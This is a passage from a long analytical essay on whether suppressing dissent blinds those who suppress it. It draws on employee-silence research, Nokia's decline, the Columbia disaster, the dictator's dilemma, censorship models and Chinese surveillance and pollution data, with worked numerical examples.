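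Employees also have their careers to think about. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, point out that silence can make sense for an employee who expects a manager to react badly. An engineer who reports a leak may save his factory a lot of money, but he receives none of it and may lose his job. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* summarises the 2003 study's interviews with 40 full-time employees, 85% of whom had at some point kept quiet about a concern. That figure counts someone who kept quiet once the same as someone who does so every week, so it doesn't measure the share of warnings an organisation loses.

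In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that silence is often collective. In their theory, managers who dislike criticism, or who assume that employees only look after themselves, centralise decisions and provide few ways to report problems. Employees compare experiences, and even those who have never spoken up come to believe that doing so is dangerous or useless. The two beliefs need different remedies, because a promise of anonymity won't encourage an employee to speak up if they think nobody will act. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

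### Being paid to agree

Employees may also change their reports because of how a firm pays them. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled a firm that judges a worker by comparing his report with his supervisor's opinion. The comparison gives him a reason to investigate, because a careful answer is more likely to match hers. But it also rewards him for guessing what she thinks.

Here is a simplified version with invented figures. The manager of the valve factory and her engineer separately estimate how many weeks late a new valve will be, and neither has anything else to go on. Her estimate has an error variance of 4, and his has an error variance of 1. The firm cuts his pay in proportion to the square of the gap between his report and her estimate. He has also overheard roughly what her estimate is, with an error variance of v. His best report is then

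report = w × what he overheard + (1 − w) × his own estimate, where w = 5/(5 + v)

The 5 is the variance of the difference between their two estimates. If v is also 5, he gives equal weight to each, so an engineer who expects a ten-week delay and has heard that his manager expects two weeks will report six.

The manager may understand all this and try to work back from six weeks to ten. But she doesn't know exactly what he overheard, so the error in what he overheard carries over into her reconstruction. The table shows the error variance of her final estimate when she combines his report with her own estimate as well as possible.

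| Error variance of what he overheard (v) | Weight he gives it (w) | Error variance of her final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| He overheard nothing | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| 0 (he knows her estimate exactly) | 1 | 4 |

Without any report, her error variance would be 4. A report from an engineer who knows exactly what she thinks doesn't reduce it, because he only repeats her own estimate. She learns less from him the more clearly she states her opinion beforehand.

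Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Suppose that on a fixed salary the engineer takes less care, which raises the error variance of his own estimate from 1 to 3, but he reports it truthfully. The manager's final error variance is then 1.7, lower than the 2.4 she gets under incentive pay from a more careful engineer who knows her opinion moderately well. If he knew little about her opinion (v = 25), she would do better to keep the incentive. Closer supervision can also cause problems. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, list creating yes-men among the problems with monitoring supervisors' decisions directly.

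Reports can be misleading even without fear or punishment, and even when the adviser and the decision-maker want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences among projects but gives no weight to her option of rejecting them all. For example, an engineer may believe that a modest repair is the best way to fix a valve, but know that his manager would buy valves from a supplier if he offered her only the repair. He therefore recommends an impressive redesign, although both would be better off with the repair.

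### Five layers between the engineer and the director

Most large organisations put several people between the engineer who notices a flaw and the director who decides what to do about it. Suppose there are five layers, and each passes on a warning with probability 0.8. Only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of warnings then reach the director, although each person passes on four out of five. If 20% of projects are flawed and nobody raises a false alarm, the probability that a project with no warning is flawed is

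0.2 × 0.67 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67) = 0.14

| Arrangement | Share of warnings that arrive | Chance that a project with no warning is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, passing on 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Three layers, each passing on 80% | 51% | 11% |
| Five layers, each passing on 80% | 33% | 14% |
| Five layers, each passing on 95% | 77% | 5% |
| Five layers, each passing on 50% | 3% | 19% |
| Five layers at 80%, plus a separate direct line that carries 80% | 87% | 3% |

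A director who knows how many warnings go missing can correct for them on average. She will expect about 14 in every hundred projects without a warning to be flawed and can set aside money for them, but she cannot tell which ones they are. Under the earlier payoffs, continuing earns 10 on a sound project and loses 30 on a flawed one. A perfect report then adds 6 per project, while the same report sent through five layers adds only 2.

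If every layer softened reports in the same predictable way, the director could correct for it, as the manager did once she had learned her engineer's code. But if a warning is dropped entirely, she can't recover it, because the flawed project then looks the same to her as a sound one.

She can inspect projects herself, though. With these payoffs, inspecting a project she has had no warning about saves her an average of 0.14 × 30, or about 4.3, so an inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than that. A direct line to the engineer helps even more, unless it fails for the same reason as the chain. An engineer who fears that his supervisor will find out may use neither the direct line nor the chain.

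### A randomised trial in a car factory

The best evidence on what an organisation gains by letting workers report upward comes from a large Chinese carmaker. In *Improving Management through Worker Evaluations*, Cai and Wang (2020) randomly chose half of 76 production teams, which had about 1,250 workers in total. Workers there anonymously rated their manager every month for eight months on organisation, fairness, openness to suggestions, adaptability and empathy. The firm posted each team's overall ratings, which counted for 20% of the manager's performance score during the first six months. Up to about 4% of a manager's monthly pay depended on them. The firm still judged the other teams' managers only by production figures and other standard measures.

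Workers in the chosen teams were 6.2 percentage points less likely to quit, a reduction of more than half. Team performance rose by 2.3%. The workers who stayed did not become more productive, but their teams lost fewer people and so had fewer beginners to train.

The carmaker could not tell from its existing figures a good manager from a poor one with able workers. The ratings provided that missing information, but they helped mainly by changing how managers behaved, not by revealing hidden defects. Workers reported more encouragement and less criticism, and in the published version Cai and Wang (2023) attribute the results to what managers learned.

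A second possible explanation is that people like being asked for their opinion. Cai and Wang mention an experiment by Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham in which workers who could answer a survey after a disappointing pay rise quit less often, even though they knew the firm would not see their answers. An employer that silences workers may therefore be worse off even if they had nothing useful to say. At the carmaker, however, results improved where managers remembered the scheme well, while how well workers remembered it made no difference. Cai and Wang therefore concluded that having a say was not the main cause of the improvement.

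The firm had not previously invited workers to rate their managers, so the trial measured the harm done by never asking for feedback rather than by punishing people who give it. The trial took place at one plant, in a company that lost more than 20% of its workers each year and so had much to gain from keeping them. Collecting the ratings took each team less than ten minutes a month. After seeing the results, the firm extended the scheme to almost 20,000 workers.

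### Losing information without fear

Parts of an organisation can also suffer from knowing too little about each other even when nobody is afraid or dishonest. In the beer game, which John Sterman used in a 1989 experiment, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player orders beer from the next one up the chain, and deliveries arrive weeks later. The players may not talk, so they see only their own stock and the orders they receive. They pay for holding unsold beer, and twice as much for failing to fill an order. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week for the rest of the game.

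This small change causes large swings in orders. The retailer runs short while waiting for deliveries and orders extra to catch up. The wholesaler mistakes the extra for lasting demand and orders even more, and so on up to the factory. When the late deliveries finally arrive, everyone has too much beer and stops ordering. The teams' costs averaged about ten times what Sterman calculated for a well-chosen ordering rule.

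Missing information explains only some of this cost. Sterman found that players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received, which they could have tracked themselves. In a 2006 study, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue told players the odds of each level of customer demand and kept those odds constant, but the swings still occurred. When players could also see everyone else's stock, the swings became smaller, especially towards the factory end of the chain, but did not disappear.

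Gérard Cachon and Marshall Fisher found much smaller benefits in a mathematical model of one supplier and several identical retailers, published in 2000. Giving the supplier the retailers' stock data lowered total costs by 2.2% on average and by at most about 12%. Cutting delivery times nearly in half saved 21%. In their model, everyone orders sensibly and knows the pattern of demand, so the supplier can already infer most of what it needs from the retailers' orders.

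Cachon and Fisher's model suggests that a well-run organisation in a stable market may lose little when its parts cannot see each other's stock, which supports one argument for the capable agent. The players in the experiments had more to gain from the same information because they ordered badly. But the model assumes that the pattern of demand never changes. When it does, even sensible managers who see only orders may take longer to notice.

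### Psychological safety

The largest body of evidence on speaking up at work concerns psychological safety, a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. In Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams in a manufacturing company, teams that felt safer did more to learn, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors. Teams that did more to learn also performed better. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues, covering 136 samples and more than 22,000 people, also linked psychological safety to learning, information sharing and performance.

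These studies mostly compare teams without changing anything, so they can't show how much of the link is cause and effect. Success may make people feel safe, and a good leader may produce both safety and results. Many also ask the same people about safety and performance, and people who like their team may rate both highly. The carmaker trial is much smaller, but it avoids these problems by assigning teams at random and using the firm's own performance data.

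In an earlier study of hospital units, Edmondson found that the better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A manager who rewards teams for reporting few problems may therefore reward the teams that are most afraid to report them.

### Nokia's smartphones

Years of fear are hard to recreate in a laboratory, so the most detailed accounts come from organisations that failed. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and 34% in 2010. It then gave up developing its own smartphone software, and Microsoft bought its phone business in 2013. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) investigates the causes of this decline through 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers and with outside experts.

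Nokia's top managers did not know how slowly their own software was progressing, although the company knew a lot about its rivals. Its strategists had fairly good specifications for the iPhone about a year before its launch, and the chief executive pressed for touch screens at every executive meeting.

Many middle managers said they feared their superiors. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people in front of colleagues. One middle manager said that a supervisor had told staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. Another said that units expecting to be late waited for another unit to admit a delay first. A vice-president who objected to impossible deadlines lost some of his responsibilities, because somebody else always promised to meet the deadlines.

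Some people kept quiet even when they knew it was against their own interests. One compared it to putting off a visit to the dentist, because he knew the problem would hurt more later but could not bring himself to mention it. Long-term rewards for honesty might not have changed his behaviour.

The false reports also made worthwhile repairs look too slow. According to one top manager, phones came out one or two years late, but people in meetings always said they were one or two months from completion. A six-month repair makes little sense for a product expected to ship in two months. Each month's report therefore gave top managers a reason to postpone the repair again, although the actual delay was long enough to complete it at least twice.

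The top managers withheld information too. They feared that if they admitted that Symbian, Nokia's main smartphone operating system, was weak, its sales and the staff's morale would collapse. Middle managers therefore heard that Nokia was ahead, and many believed that the iPhone was a bad phone. They saw little reason to risk an argument over a danger they did not know about. By withholding the bad news from their staff, the top managers may have deprived themselves of the warnings they needed.

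Nokia's top managers also had no other good source of information. None of them was a software engineer, so they could not judge from a prototype how much work remained. When Nokia launched the N97 in 2009 to compete with the iPhone, the N97's poor quality surprised at least one of them.

The interviews took place after the failure, when top and middle managers each had reasons to blame the other group. Vuori and Huy compared separate accounts of the same events and found documents from the time that mentioned fear. They also sent their findings to 331 people who had been managers at Nokia during the period. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 agreed with the findings.

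Even if the account is accurate, honest reports might not have saved Nokia. Between 2007 and 2010 its share of all mobile phones fell from 38% to 29%, but Motorola's fell from 14% to 2% and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%. The only established manufacturer that Vuori and Huy describe as seeming to prosper is Samsung, which adopted Google's software. With better information, Nokia might have done the same, or it might have declined anyway but better understood why. Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause.

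Their later research suggests that an organisation can repair some of this damage. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) describes their study of how Nokia changed its strategy, based on 120 interviews. They credit Nokia's board with increasing trust by setting new rules for discussions with top managers, and with generating many options so that managers were less attached to the existing plan.

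### The loss of Columbia

NASA managers kept receiving evidence of a dangerous problem but gradually stopped treating it as a warning. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause as the foam.

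The shuttle's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris, yet debris had hit the shuttle on every flight. As flights kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In October 2002, foam came off the same part of the tank as the piece that later damaged Columbia. For the first time, NASA did not classify a foam loss from that area as an anomaly. It assigned engineers to find the cause, but their deadline slipped until after Columbia's launch.

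A record of safe flights was weak evidence that foam was harmless. Foam had come off that part of the tank on six known flights before Columbia's last one. If one such loss in ten were fatal, there would still be a 53% chance of surviving six in a row. NASA did not know about two of the six until the Board asked it to look at old images again, so it had based its confidence on four cases. At the same fatality rate, the chance of surviving four in a row would be 66%.

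Photo analysts noticed the strike on film the day after launch, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. Engineers then asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers cancelled a request that had not come through official channels. NASA usually required proof that the shuttle was safe, but the engineers now had to prove that it was unsafe, and they needed the pictures to do that. A manager who demands certainty before paying for a test puts her engineer in the same position.

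The missing pictures might have mattered. At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had understood the damage early in the flight. It judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but feasible. It is therefore plausible that NASA would have acted differently had it known, as the argument's fifth premise requires, though nobody can say whether a rescue would have succeeded.

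NASA also failed to meet its own goals. Its managers were trying to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent out a screensaver that counted down to the date. Some senior managers denied that there was undue pressure to meet it, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board found that the evidence supported the workforce. After the accident, shuttles did not fly again until July 2005, and the section did not reach orbit until October 2007. These delays were a far smaller loss than the deaths of the astronauts, who had not made the decisions about the foam or the pictures.

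### Organisations that succeeded despite fear or secrecy

Nokia and Columbia became case studies because they ended badly. To tell whether fear causes failure, a researcher also needs to know how common fear is in organisations that did not fail. Suppose 60% of organisations frighten their staff. If fear makes no difference, 60% of failures will involve frightened staff. If fear doubles the risk of failure from 5% to 10%, the figure rises to 75%. Someone who studies only failures will find fear in most of them either way. It is also an investigator's job to look for faults. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that a report on the good things NASA does would have been even thicker.

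Fear accompanied Nokia's rise as well as its fall. The feared chairman was chief executive from 1992 to 2006, when the company came to dominate the industry, and one middle manager dated the growing fear to the late 1990s. Fear may have done little harm while Nokia competed mainly on hardware, which its leaders understood. It may have done more once software became decisive, because they could not judge software themselves and depended on reports from below.

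Vuori and Huy compare Nokia with Apple under Steve Jobs. Jobs also frightened his managers, and Apple was famously secretive, but he worked closely on the iPhone and spent part of every day for six months helping to refine its display. Vuori and Huy suggest that his managers could be as scared as Nokia's but could not mislead him about the technology, because his own knowledge substituted for their reports. They add that his less technical successor, Tim Cook, released a maps application in 2012 with so many errors that Apple advised customers to use rival products. This is one example from outside the company, and Apple remained highly successful, so it is only weak evidence that Apple had lost this source of information under Cook.

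The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, does not fit easily with the claim that suppression leads to failure. The US Army told most workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks, and the project still succeeded within a few years. However, in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed some of the work. He supervised technicians who ran long calculations without knowing their purpose, and they completed three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them what the work was for, they devised better methods and completed nine problems in three months.

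Secrecy at the Oak Ridge uranium plant could have killed people, because the workers did not know that storing too much uranium together could start a nuclear reaction, or that water made this more likely. When Feynman went there to explain the danger, he told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers knew how the material behaved. The officers agreed to tell the staff.

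## Can a ruler silence the public and stay informed?

A company director who suspects that her managers are hiding a problem can ask the engineers, but a ruler who has frightened a whole country has no one to ask who isn't afraid of him. If nothing can replace what people no longer tell him, suppression leaves him ignorant, as the argument's fourth premise requires. Rulers have tried many replacements, including informers, secret polls and cameras, and some of them work.

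### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler threatens his subjects, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, and the less he knows about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as he becomes more powerful.

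*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the dilemma with Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In 1968 he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia before a cheering crowd in the centre of Bucharest. In December 1989 he spoke in the same square to a crowd that Party officials had hastily assembled, and people jeered. The film of the speech shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

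Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because repression also protects a ruler directly. The police who frighten people into showing support can also break up a revolt. Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to find out when the loss of information outweighs this protection.

### When the dilemma disappears

In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see the same public sign, such as the behaviour of a crowd. People always cheer a popular ruler. They also cheer an unpopular one with probability q, out of fear, and q is higher in a more repressive state. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, and the opposition sees his decision before choosing whether to challenge him. He falls only if he is unpopular, the opposition challenges him and he has not mobilised. Mobilising is expensive, but less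 so in a more repressive state, where the forces are already on the payroll.

If the crowd jeers, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises and survives. Cheers are harder to interpret. If p is the probability that he is popular before anyone sees the crowd, then

P(popular, given cheers) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

As repression increases, q rises and cheers become weaker evidence that the ruler is popular. The opposition challenges an unmobilised ruler if the probability that he is unpopular exceeds k, the cost of a challenge divided by the value of holding power.

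In this example with invented figures, p and k are both 0.4, and repressiveness ranges from 0 to 1. The value of q equals the repressiveness, and mobilising carries a penalty of 1 minus the repressiveness. Staying in power is worth 1 to the ruler. The last two columns of the table account for jeering crowds as well as cheering ones.

| Repressiveness | Chance that he is popular, given cheers | What happens after cheers | Overall risk of overthrow | Ruler's expected payoff |
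|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77% | He does not mobilise, and nobody challenges him | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 63% | He does not mobilise, and nobody challenges him | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 57% | He does not mobilise, and the opposition challenges him | 30% | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 49% | He mobilises | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 43% | He mobilises | 0 | 0.90 |

Below about 0.44, cheers are credible enough to keep the opposition at home, so the ruler has no dilemma. Between about 0.44 and 0.55, the ruler bets that the cheers are sincere, and the opposition bets that they are not. Gehlbach and colleagues place Ceaușescu in this range. Above 0.55, the ruler mobilises regardless of what the crowd does.

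Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds in the middle of the scale, where a ruler who becomes slightly more repressive goes from complete safety to a 30% risk of overthrow, but not at the top. The most repressive ruler in the table learns the least from a cheering crowd but has the highest payoff. His response works whether or not people support him, so he doesn't need to know if they do. The middle range disappears if the ruler is likely enough to be popular. With p at 0.5 instead of 0.4, a ruler who became more repressive would go straight from having no dilemma to always mobilising.

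These payoffs leave out the cost of building the security forces. The model also treats mobilised forces as always obedient, but the Romanian army changed sides the day after Ceaușescu's speech. A ruler who relies on soldiers instead of information about the public still needs to know what the soldiers think, and they have the same reasons as the public to hide it.

### When the opposition is ignorant too

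At a repressiveness of 0.4, the ruler is unpopular and hears cheers anyway 24% of the time. This serious blind spot does him no harm, because his opponents hear the same cheers and stay at home. Learning the truth in private would not help him, since he already survives without mobilising. The argument's fifth premise, that he would have acted differently had he known, is false in this case.

Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the dictator's dilemma is largely a problem of what the opposition believes, not only of what the dictator knows. Fear stops people from telling the ruler, or each other, that they dislike him. They cite political scientist Susanne Lohmann's argument that the extent of discontent became common knowledge among East Germans only after people had protested. Shared ignorance protects a ruler until some event ends it, and he may then learn how widespread discontent is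 at the same time as everyone else.

Gehlbach and colleagues show that a ruler in the dangerous middle range can use a managed election to give the opposition more convincing evidence of his popularity. He decides which candidates may stand and where observers may go, so that he always wins if he is popular and usually wins if he isn't. In the example with a repressiveness of 0.5, he does best with an election that an unpopular ruler would win eight times in nine. After a victory, the opposition considers him 60% likely to be popular, which is just enough to deter it from trying to overthrow him. His overall risk of overthrow drops from 30% to about 3%, and his expected payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.82.

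The ruler has to accept some risk of losing, because a certain victory would convince nobody. The more repressive the state, the less the cheers mean and the more honest the election has to be. At 0.7, an unpopular ruler can win only about 63% of the time. Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile both lost at the polls and stepped down. Ceaușescu could not use this method, because Romania allowed only candidates from an official "national front".

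*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025) emphasises that manipulating information in this way can lead to more repression. If the ruler in the example could not raise repressiveness above 0.7, he would choose about 0.44 without elections and 0.5 with them. An earlier version (Gehlbach and Luo, 2022) found that the dilemma disappears completely if a dictator can adjust punishments to produce exactly the amount of self-censorship he wants. Probably no real ruler has such fine control over how afraid people are.

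### How much should a government censor?

In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, the same four political scientists (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2021) also modelled a government that chooses how much bad news to block. They assume that blocked news reaches neither the citizens nor the government. This happens when people censor themselves, or when local censors don't report what they delete.

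Times are good with probability p and bad otherwise. Citizens cooperate with the government only if they think times are good with probability at least x. The government can also force them to cooperate, at a cost. If times are bad, some bad news appears, and the government blocks a share q of it. The share that suits the government best is

q = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

If p is 0.4, x is 0.5 and repression costs a tenth of what cooperation is worth, the best share is two thirds.

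| Share of bad news blocked | Chance of good times, given no news | How often the government represses | Government's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 0.94 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 20% | 0.98 |
| All | 40% | 100% | 0.90 |

With no censorship, citizens learn about every bad period, and the government has to repress in all of them. If it blocks two thirds of this news, citizens who hear nothing are just willing to cooperate, so the government represses only when bad news gets through. If it blocks everything, hearing nothing no longer reassures citizens. Total censorship is then worse for the government than none, because it has to repress all the time, including the 40% of the time when citizens would have cooperated if they had known the truth.

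This is weaker evidence than it seems that suppression harms the suppressor by blinding it, because the government's expected payoff did not rise when Gehlbach and colleagues also gave it a private source that survives its own censorship. If the source caught a quarter of the news that the government hid from citizens, the government in the example could block 89% of bad news instead of 67%, but it would still have to repress 20% of the time and its expected payoff would still be 0.98.

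The private source doesn't help because citizens can see whether the government is repressing, and they cooperate freely only if times are good in at least half of the periods without repression. Since times are good 40% of the time, citizens can cooperate freely at most 80% of the time, however much the government knows.

Shadmehr and Bernhardt's *State Censorship* similarly finds that a ruler would always do better if he could commit to censoring slightly less, even though he sees every story he censors and so loses no information. When he decides whether to hide a story, he compares the risk of revolt if people read it with the risk if they see no news, but he overlooks the effect on all the other days. Citizens know that he hides bad stories, so they are suspicious whenever they see no news, and they become more suspicious the more he hides.

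A ruler can therefore gain when censorship becomes harder. Shadmehr and Bernhardt suggest that he might give the job to officials known to dislike it. They also prove that a rise in the cost of censorship helps him only if the cost is already fairly high. When the cost is almost zero, he censors so much that a small rise mostly adds to his total cost.

In these models, citizens draw the correct conclusion from silence, but many real people may not. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, notes that people often don't look for alternative news even when they could find it, perhaps because they don't see official news as biased. A ruler whose public trusts official news can hide more before people become suspicious of the silence.

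### Channels that rulers leave open

Many authoritarian governments keep some sources of criticism open. According to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023), they run opinion polls that only officials may read and set up petition systems because they want to know what the public thinks without letting members of the public find out what others think.

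In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued that a ruler's income affects how much freedom he gives the press. As Shadmehr and Bernhardt summarise their model, the ruler cannot see how the economy is doing and relies on media reports that may be distorted. If he censors the press, he can no longer tell good officials from bad ones, so officials have less reason to work hard.

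Consider two rulers who each have an income of 100. One gets all of it from taxes, and the other gets 90 from oil and 10 from taxes. Lazy officials lose a quarter of the tax revenue, which costs the first ruler 25 and the second only 2.5. If a freer press would prevent that loss but add a risk of revolt that each ruler counts as a loss of 10, the first should allow it and the second should not. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin compared countries over time and found that the media were less free where there was more oil, especially outside democracies. This fits their theory, but oil money can also pay for censors and police, which would produce the same pattern.

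The best-known evidence on what a government lets the public say comes from China. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones later disappeared. Posts that criticised the government were no more likely to disappear than others. Censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, even when those posts supported the government.

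This kind of censorship stops citizens from organising but lets them keep complaining where officials can read it. But Talgatova reviews later studies in which censors also removed criticism unrelated to protests. One found that Chinese censors tolerated complaints about the government's performance more than challenges to the Communist Party's right to rule. A government that censors this way may learn a lot about bad hospitals but little about whether people want a different government. King, Pan and Roberts also could not count the posts that people were too afraid to write.

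Private companies can make the ruler's information worse without his knowledge. Talgatova cites research on Russia in which media firms removed advertisements with anti-government messages without being ordered to. A government that deletes a post can keep a copy, but it may never hear of an advertisement that a nervous company rejected. Gehlbach and colleagues point out in their study of censorship that even a government with a copy doesn't find out how many people would have "liked" the post.

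In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu analysed 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, to see how much useful information remained despite censorship. Millions of posts discussed protests, and even more made explicit accusations of corruption. The posts helped predict specific protests and later corruption charges against specific people.

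A government that watched Weibo could therefore have learned where trouble was likely and which officials to investigate. The study doesn't show how often leaders used the posts this way, and some posts may have led to charges by embarrassing the authorities into acting. Its data also end in 2013, before years of tighter control over what people could publish.

Other channels never become public. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), Martin Dimitrov studied how communist governments tracked discontent. According to a summary by NCUSCR, an American organisation for relations with China, these governments developed sophisticated systems that used the party, the security services and internal journalism, which is reporting written for officials rather than the public. Dimitrov argues that single-party states have lasted longer than other dictatorships partly because such channels pass information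 to leaders confidentially.

This directly challenges the dictator's dilemma, because a ruler can silence the public and still read detailed reports about it. But the communist governments of Eastern Europe had these systems too, and they fell in 1989. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informers. By then, the main problem for East Germany's leaders was a shortage of useful responses, which better reports could not fix, as in Ashby's game. The Soviet Union would no longer send troops to rescue them, and they weren't willing to make the changes people wanted.

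### Officials who decide what the ruler hears

Public complaints usually reach a ruler through officials, and some of the complaints are about those officials. In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen studied an agency in China that monitored online complaints for its superiors. They compared the agency's internal reports with what citizens had posted. The agency systematically left out complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or people connected to them through patronage.

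The officials who prepared the reports mostly left out the wrongdoing instead of inventing something or deleting the original post. Anyone could still read the complaints online, but the senior officials relied on a summary. They had allowed people to speak and set up an office to listen, but still missed the information they most needed to control their subordinates. Like yes men in a company, the people reporting to them had more to gain from keeping their superiors ignorant than from informing them.

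A ruler can sometimes fix this by collecting information without relying on a person to report it. In the 2010s, China replaced air pollution monitoring that local officials could influence with automatic stations that sent their readings directly to the central government. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu made 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after monitoring became automatic.

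Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35% as soon as the automatic stations started working, and they stayed higher. Cities switched on different dates, and the air is unlikely to have become that much dirtier in each city on the day it switched. The increase therefore suggests that the earlier figures were too low. On average, they were about 74% of what the automatic stations would have recorded.

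The central government lost accurate information about its own officials, and residents were also misinformed about air quality. After the change, online searches for face masks and air filters increased. People had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

China got better pollution figures without freeing its press, a clear case of a substitute channel working in a state that silences critics. But the method suits quantities that a machine can measure directly, and no machine measures how many people would join a protest if they thought others would. It also fails if officials can control the machine.

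A later Chinese system failed in the same way. During the covid pandemic, phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red "health code" that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, many customers of rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their money and planned to protest. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), local officials reportedly turned these customers' codes red to stop them from travelling. A red code could then mean a risk of infection or a bank customer who might protest, and the central government could not tell which from the data alone.

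Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials can distort such data in either direction. Officials report too few incidents if leaders demand stability, and too many threats, to show how hard they are working, if leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have a reason to exaggerate how reliable those systems are.

### Does digital surveillance solve the problem?

Surveillance seems to remove the need for honest reports, because it records what people do whether or not they want the government to know. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that artificial intelligence might turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into an advantage. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) makes the argument more precisely. A ruler who cannot identify his enemies has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by paying for schools and clinics.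 If surveillance identifies the most radical opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Imagine a town of 1,000 people, 20 of whom would lead a revolt. If the ruler doesn't know which 20, he has to spend 1 on benefits for each resident, or 1,000 in total. If surveillance costs 300 and each arrest costs 10, he can stop the revolt for 500. He saves half the money, 20 people go to prison, and the other 980 lose their benefits.

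Xu tested this by comparing changes in places in China after they acquired digital surveillance systems with changes in places that acquired them at other times. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the published version, reports that surveillance increased arrests of political activists and decreased the provision of public goods. Xu concludes that better information for the government makes citizens of dictatorships worse off. This counts against the idea that a better-informed ruler would govern better, which is often assumed by people who hope that a ruler will harm himself by suppressing information.

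In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace took the opposite view, arguing that AI can make a dictator's decisions worse. Farrell's later summary gives two main reasons. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic will manipulate it, and a program trained on manipulated statistics will repeat the errors. Once the program's conclusions guide policy, the policy produces more data of the same kind. Democracies have this problem too, but their critics can point out the errors, which few people in a dictatorship dare to do.

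Suppose police watch one district more closely because a program rates it as disloyal. They will record more offences there than in an equally disloyal district that they ignore, and those records will seem to confirm the program's rating. The error grows unless somebody checks the other district. Farrell fairly describes the essay's statements as "plausibility claims", since the essay did not measure how often this happens or how much it harms a ruler.

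Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested part of the argument by examining how well a program can learn to recognise politically sensitive posts from people who censor themselves. As Farrell describes the study, Yang used 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese social media company's model that rates how politically sensitive a post is. Yang reports in his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), that the program became less accurate where censorship and repression had been greater. Giving it many more posts of the same kind hardly helped.

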